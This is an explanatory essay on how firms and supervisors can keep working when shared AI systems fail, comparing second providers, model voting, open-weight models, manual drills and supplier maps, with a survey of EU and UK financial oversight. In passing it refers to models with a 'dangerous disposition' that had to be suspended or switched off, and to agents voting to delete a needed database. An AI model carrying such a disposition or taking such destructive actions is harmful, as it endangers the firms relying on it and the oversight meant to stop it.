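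Recent retirees could add to this capacity. They learned the work before AI and need little training if the rules have not changed much since they left. If four people retire each year from a firm with 100 employees, 20 will have retired in the past five years. If a quarter of them came back, the firm would have five more workers. But several hospitals may be counting on the same retired nurses. A hospital could call them all in if only its own AI failed, but would have to share them if the other hospitals' AI failed at the same time.

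Written procedures help in a similar way, by letting people do work they only partly remember or never learned. They are most useful for routine tasks such as taking payments or recording admissions, and less useful for skills that people don't learn from a manual, such as finding an adenoma.

Regions with little AI may also be able to help, though differences in language and rules are often a bigger obstacle than distance. A Romanian bank clerk may know how to assess a loan by hand but not speak Danish, know Danish law or have permission to see the records. Skilled people from a region with the same language and similar rules would find it much easier to help.

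Most failures so far have been short. The outages of 2025 and 2026 ended within a day, and Anthropic's suspended models were back in under three weeks. During failures of this length, the people who did the work last year can fill in well, and there are still plenty of them.

### Hours, weeks and years

The length of a failure changes which of the three tests matters most.

| Length of failure | People | Suppliers | Capacity for others |
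|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Much of the work can wait | Stocks cover most gaps | Seldom needed, except in emergencies |
| Weeks | Those who remember the old methods carry the load | Stocks run out | Overtime and retirees help, but people tire |
| Years | Firms must train many people again | Firms can find or create other suppliers | New staff add to it slowly |

A failure of a few hours mainly affects work that cannot wait, such as emergency care or stopping a fraudulent payment. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters can write the urgent ones by hand and the rest that evening.

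Over weeks, unfinished work piles up. Suppose an office can do 70% of its normal work without AI and can work 10% above normal once the AI is back. Each day of failure leaves 30% of a day's work undone, which takes three days to clear. After a four-week failure, the office therefore needs another twelve weeks to catch up, and it has no staff to lend during that time. Suppliers also matter most at this stage, because stocks are running out and nobody has had time to arrange alternatives.

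A failure of several months may in some ways be harder to handle than one that lasts for years, because it is too long to cover with overtime and stocks but too short to train many new people. Given years, a wholesaler can go back to planning deliveries by telephone, and a bank can rebuild its lending department. The danger in a long failure is that a second industry breaks down while the first is still recovering, so that the two failures overlap.

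A long recovery also requires people who can teach others to work without AI. Most firms that use AI today have plenty, because their staff were doing the same jobs without it a few years ago. In the office where 8% of the staff leave each year, only 43% of the staff after ten years would have learned the job without AI, and they would have to teach the other 57% while keeping the work going. If several industries were in the same position, they could not borrow teachers from one another, and an industry that had never used AI would have few people who knew the other industries' work.

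## What restores independence, and what only appears to

A firm that can't get help from industries that use little AI has to arrange its own backup. Most of the usual safeguards help, but each removes only part of what the main system and its backup share. How much they help depends on whether the failure is an outage, a refusal of access by a provider or a government, an error that different models share, or a dangerous disposition in a model's weights.

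### A second provider

A firm's obvious safeguard against an outage is a second provider. Its software sends each request to the main model, then to the backup if it gets an error or no reply. The firm no longer depends on a single provider's machines, finances and decisions, but it still depends on whatever the two providers share. For the providers of Claude and Grok, that may have included equipment in Memphis.

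Suppose a firm's main provider and its backup are each down for 40 hours a year, independently. Both are down at the same time for only about 11 minutes a year. But if the switch to the backup fails in one outage out of ten, perhaps because a password has expired, the firm loses about four hours a year. Testing the switch would then help far more than signing up a third provider.

After a Claude outage on 2 June 2026, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) was lukewarm about switching automatically to another model. Switching adds complexity, and a different model gives different answers, so a firm needs a set of tests for every model it might use. Thoughtworks suggests that a firm could avoid some of these problems by getting the same model from another host. A hospital might buy model M from a cloud company as well as from M's developer, and its letters would stay much the same during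 an outage. But a second host doesn't help if M has a flaw or the developer withdraws it everywhere.

Switching to a backup in the middle of a job is harder than switching between jobs. Jia, Eling and Wang point out in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025) that multi-step work can irreversibly lose its progress when the AI service is interrupted. If a backup takes over a half-finished payment run, it needs a record of which payments have gone out, or it may send some twice.

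A backup can also be too small. American banks rely on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, which made more than 54 million transfers in the first quarter of 2026. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that private alternatives lack the capacity to handle all those transactions. An AI provider may likewise struggle to serve a failed rival's users in addition to its own, so a backup contract is worth more if it reserves capacity.

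### Voting among models

A majority vote among several models corrects a mistake that only one of them makes, but not one that most of them share. It can't help with the questions counted in the all-wrong rate, because no model answers those correctly.

The voters may also share their evidence. Suppose five AI agents vote on whether to delete a copy of a company's database, and three approvals are enough. Three of the agents consult the same monitoring feed. If the feed is out of date and shows the copy as unused, all three may approve, and the company loses data it needs. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure this weakness by the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough voters to carry the decision. In this example the number is one, because a fault in the feed reaches three voters.

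Adding more agents while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the number of sources that must fail before a bad deletion is approved, because the three agents that read the shared feed can still approve it by themselves. Requiring four approvals raises that number to two if the other agents each have their own source, but it also blocks more safe deletions. Discovering another shared source can lower the number but never raise it, as He and Yu also prove. A company that hasn't looked hard for shared sources may therefore overestimate the safety of its votes.

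Using different models doesn't solve this problem. One fault in a shared feed can mislead three different models. If three copies of one model each read their own source and two must approve, it takes two faults in the sources to get a bad decision through. A flaw in the model could still affect all three copies, so a firm needs different models reading different sources to protect against both kinds of fault. A bank checking a certificate, for instance, could include a call to the issuing office in one of its checks. He and Yu's results come from proofs and simulations, so they show how a vote can fail but not how often votes fail in practice.

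Software engineers have much longer experience of voting, with mixed results. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compares several experiments in N-version programming. In the NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, a voting group of three failed on average a quarter as often as a single program. In a later experiment on flight-control software, a group of three failed about one-thirteenth as often, mainly because the programs were better and had fewer faults in common.

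Many of the shared faults came from the specification, the document that told every team what to build. In one experiment on software for shutting down a reactor, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. An AI model's instructions play a similar role. If a bank gives three models the same outdated lending rule, all three may apply it correctly and approve the same wrong loans.

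Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. In Bishop's example, a railway signalling system can safely stop either of two trains, so both choices are correct, but the versions must agree on one. Three models can vote on whether to approve a loan, but a discharge letter has many acceptable wordings, so it is hard to vote on unless someone breaks it into separate points, such as the dose of each drug.

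### A model on the firm's own machines

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A firm that runs such an open-weight model on its own machines no longer needs the developer's data centre or continued cooperation. It can also keep using an old version for as long as it likes, whereas OpenAI's customers lose access to GPT-5 on the date OpenAI chooses.

A firm that uses an open-weight model still has that model's mistakes. In the hiring experiment by Krishnan and colleagues, fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model, shared errors.

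Downloading a model also copies any dangerous disposition it has. The owner can switch off its own copy without waiting for a provider, but nobody can correct or switch off every copy centrally, the way Anthropic could with Fable 5.

The main cost is equipment that stands idle. Suppose a backup that could do all of a bank's AI work would cost $600,000 a year in machines and staff. If only a fifth of the work cannot wait, a smaller backup might cost $150,000 a year. The bank must also test the backup occasionally on real cases. Machines on its own premises still need electricity and, eventually, replacement chips from the same few suppliers.

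### People who practise without AI

Manual procedures don't use a model, so they offer some protection against all four failures. They still rely on the building, the staff and the records. If a hospital keeps its patient records in the same cloud as its AI, one outage may take out both, leaving nurses with paper forms but no list of patients' allergies.

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Airline pilots use automatic systems for most of a flight, but they regularly practise emergencies in simulators. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. Those pilots had all learned to fly by hand, so their original training was apparently not enough to maintain the skill. The fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors,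 if lost skill caused it, would be another example.

The interval between an office's drills limits how long a broken procedure can go unnoticed. If a procedure is equally likely to stop working at any time of year, an annual drill reveals the problem after six months on average, and a quarterly drill after about six weeks.

Regular drills without AI can reduce output only slightly. The 100 clerks in the earlier example handle 1,500 cases a day with AI and 1,000 without it. If they all work without AI for one day each quarter, their office handles 2,000 fewer cases a year out of about 375,000, or roughly half of one per cent. The office should count the cases it finishes and check them for errors, because a drill can seem to go smoothly when people leave the difficult cases until the next day. A one-day drill can't reveal problems that take weeks to appear, such as exhaustion, so one department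 could occasionally try a longer exercise.

Some fallbacks need no extra people. Thoughtworks recommends that programs switch to keyword search when their AI search fails. It also suggests that if programmers' output halves whenever their AI assistant is down, the firm may have neglected its documentation and training.

### Maps of suppliers' suppliers

A supplier map can show a firm which coupling factors it has, but it doesn't remove them. European financial firms already have part of such a map, because EU law requires them to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. In September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Third-party Risk Management*, the European Banking Authority made clear that firms must map all their third-party dependencies, but it did so in guidelines that cover only non-digital services.

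Contracts give the most information about direct suppliers. EU supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that such outages show the importance of the suppliers' own suppliers. Supervisors might reach them by examining how the listed companies use subcontractors.

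A map also goes out of date. The firm that chose Grok as its backup for Claude in April 2026 would have needed to update its map in May, when Anthropic rented Colossus 1. A contract could require each provider to report such changes, though this would take some staff time and might raise the price. Even a complete, current map would not show which mistakes two models share.

The table compares the safeguards, assuming that the firm has tested each one.

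| Safeguard | Outage | Refusal of access | Shared error | Dangerous disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model from a second host | Helps if the hosts share no site or network | Helps only if the model stays available elsewhere | No help | No help |
| Second provider with automatic switching | Helps if the providers share no site or network | Helps unless both refuse | Helps only where the second model is right | Helps if the second model lacks it |
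| Voting among models | Helps only if the vote can go ahead with a model missing | Same as for an outage | Corrects minority errors, but not faulty shared evidence | Helps if most of the models lack it |
| Open-weight model on own machines | Helps if the firm's own site works | Helps | Little help | Owner can stop its copy but needs a replacement |
| Manual procedures with drills | Helps, with less capacity | Helps, with less capacity | Helps where people catch the error | Helps, with less capacity |
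| Map of suppliers' suppliers | Shows shared sites and networks | Shows which services would stop | Little help | Shows where the model is in use |

### What supervisors do

Financial supervisors already oversee some shared technology suppliers directly. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has let the three European Supervisory Authorities designate suppliers as critical to the financial sector. They start from financial firms' registers of contracts, then assess each supplier's importance to the whole system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it (European Supervisory Authorities, 2025). One authority leads the review of a designated supplier's risk management and can make recommendations. Banks remain responsible for their own continuity, according to Libnanews' *Banks*.

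The EU list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. As of 2 December 2026, it included no specialist AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date.

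The Treasury designated the first four suppliers under Britain's critical third parties regime with effect from 13 July 2026. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as companies belonging to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Regulators can collect information from them, assess their resilience and enforce rules, but only for the important services they provide to finance. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to consider specific AI firms as well, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). The Treasury expects to designate more suppliers but to keep the number small, as HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* reports.

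Britain's only designations appear to be the four it made in July, so neither regime seems to have designated a specialist model developer by early December 2026. Google, which develops Gemini, is a partial exception, but both regimes list its cloud business.

Financial regulation still has some effect on model developers through their customers. In July 2026, the European authorities issued a statement on how financial firms should manage risks from the most advanced AI models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, the statement imposed no new legal duties on AI suppliers. But DORA already requires financial firms to include terms on disaster recovery, inspection and termination in their contracts with technology suppliers.

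Supervisors look beyond the banks themselves because many technology failures start at outside suppliers. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them began with a supplier's failure, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of the incidents caused little or no disruption. The figures cover all kinds of digital systems, so they can't show how much AI contributed.

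The European Central Bank plans to review banks' dependence on cloud companies in 2027–29, including whether a bank could maintain or restore critical functions if a supplier could no longer serve it, Libnanews reports. According to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*, the European Banking Authority's September guidelines require exit strategies for important functions and bar firms from becoming "empty shells". That would be a sensible rule for AI too, but the guidelines leave digital services to DORA.

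The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally but cannot compel them to act. In October 2025, it published indicators for monitoring AI, with a case study on financial institutions' reliance on a few AI suppliers (FSB, 2025). According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and that dependence on suppliers was particularly hard to monitor, partly because data were limited.

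The FSB followed this in June 2026 with draft practices for adopting AI. Orrick (2026) explains that some of them would help with the risks of the most advanced models, although they were not written for those risks or meant as an international standard. The final version came out on 15 October. Of its twelve practices, four concern firm-wide governance and eight concern managing AI from introduction to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

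Rules outside finance overlap with these but are less specific about shared suppliers. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, as well as cloud and data-centre companies. It requires organisations to manage security risks from their direct suppliers but has no equivalent of DORA's joint EU list. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed letting regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as health care.

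A supervisor that looks at only one sector can miss that another sector relies on the same model. A banking authority may know that forty banks use model M but not that hospitals do too. Supervising suppliers individually is also better suited to outages than to shared errors. Authorities could examine two model developers, find both well run, and never learn that their models accept the same forged document.

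### The cost of diversity

There are serious arguments against diversity. A firm that spreads its work over several models sends some of it to models less accurate than the best one, and pays for more contracts, tests and training. The additional parts can have their own faults, and every decision may come to depend on the program that switches between the models or counts their votes.

Developers may also need more data to build models that fail independently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from chance during training from errors that come from gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can help with the first kind, because a new run may avoid the error, but it generally can't fix the second.

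Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If it contains nobody, every model trained on that sample may reject the group's qualified members, however many models there are. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, solving this problem requires more data. Their theorem covers only simple yes-or-no classifiers, so it doesn't establish how much more data a language model would need.

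A backup can be worth its cost even when its owner loses money on it, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a hospital spends $200,000 a year on a backup that its staff practise using, and the backup saves it an average of $100,000 a year in losses. The hospital would reasonably decline to pay. But if the backup also saves neighbouring hospitals and their patients $300,000 a year, by keeping beds open when the others' systems fail, the city gains a net $200,000 a year. That could justify a public subsidy or a rule for all hospitals. The benefit depends on the backup continuing to run, so this argument doesn't support paying for a second model that would fail along with the first.

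Quality matters as well. Bishop calculates when a vote among three programs is better than relying on one. If each program has an independent probability *p* of being free of faults, the probability that at least two of the three are fault-free is

p²(3 − 2p).

He makes the pessimistic assumption that faulty programs all have the same fault, so two faulty programs can always outvote a good one.

| Chance that each program is fault-free | Risk with one program | Risk with a vote among three |
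|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.03% |

Voting makes results worse when the programs are poor and helps most when they are already good. Every AI model has some faults, but the same calculation applies to a particular flaw that each model might have. If the models tend to share that flaw, the benefit is smaller than in the table.

The money might also be better spent on testing. If the money for two extra programs could instead raise the first one's chance of being fault-free from 90% to 98%, the single program would have a 2% risk, compared with 2.8% for the vote. A second version can help with that testing even if the firm never puts it into use. In one experiment Bishop describes, engineers ran different versions on the same inputs and investigated every disagreement, which revealed 31 of 33 known faults. A bank could run two models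 on last year's loan applications, investigate the cases where they disagree, and then use only the better one. This comparison would still miss mistakes that both models made.

One well-tested system is therefore the better choice when the alternatives are much weaker, or when they rely on the same data and machines. It is also good enough for work that can wait until the system is repaired. For work that can't wait, a backup that works differently may help a firm more than another model would. Bishop gives the example of Canada's CANDU reactors, in which two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so either can shut down the reactor on its own. A hospital could likewise use one good AI system to check prescriptions and have its pharmacists regularly check a day's prescriptions without it.
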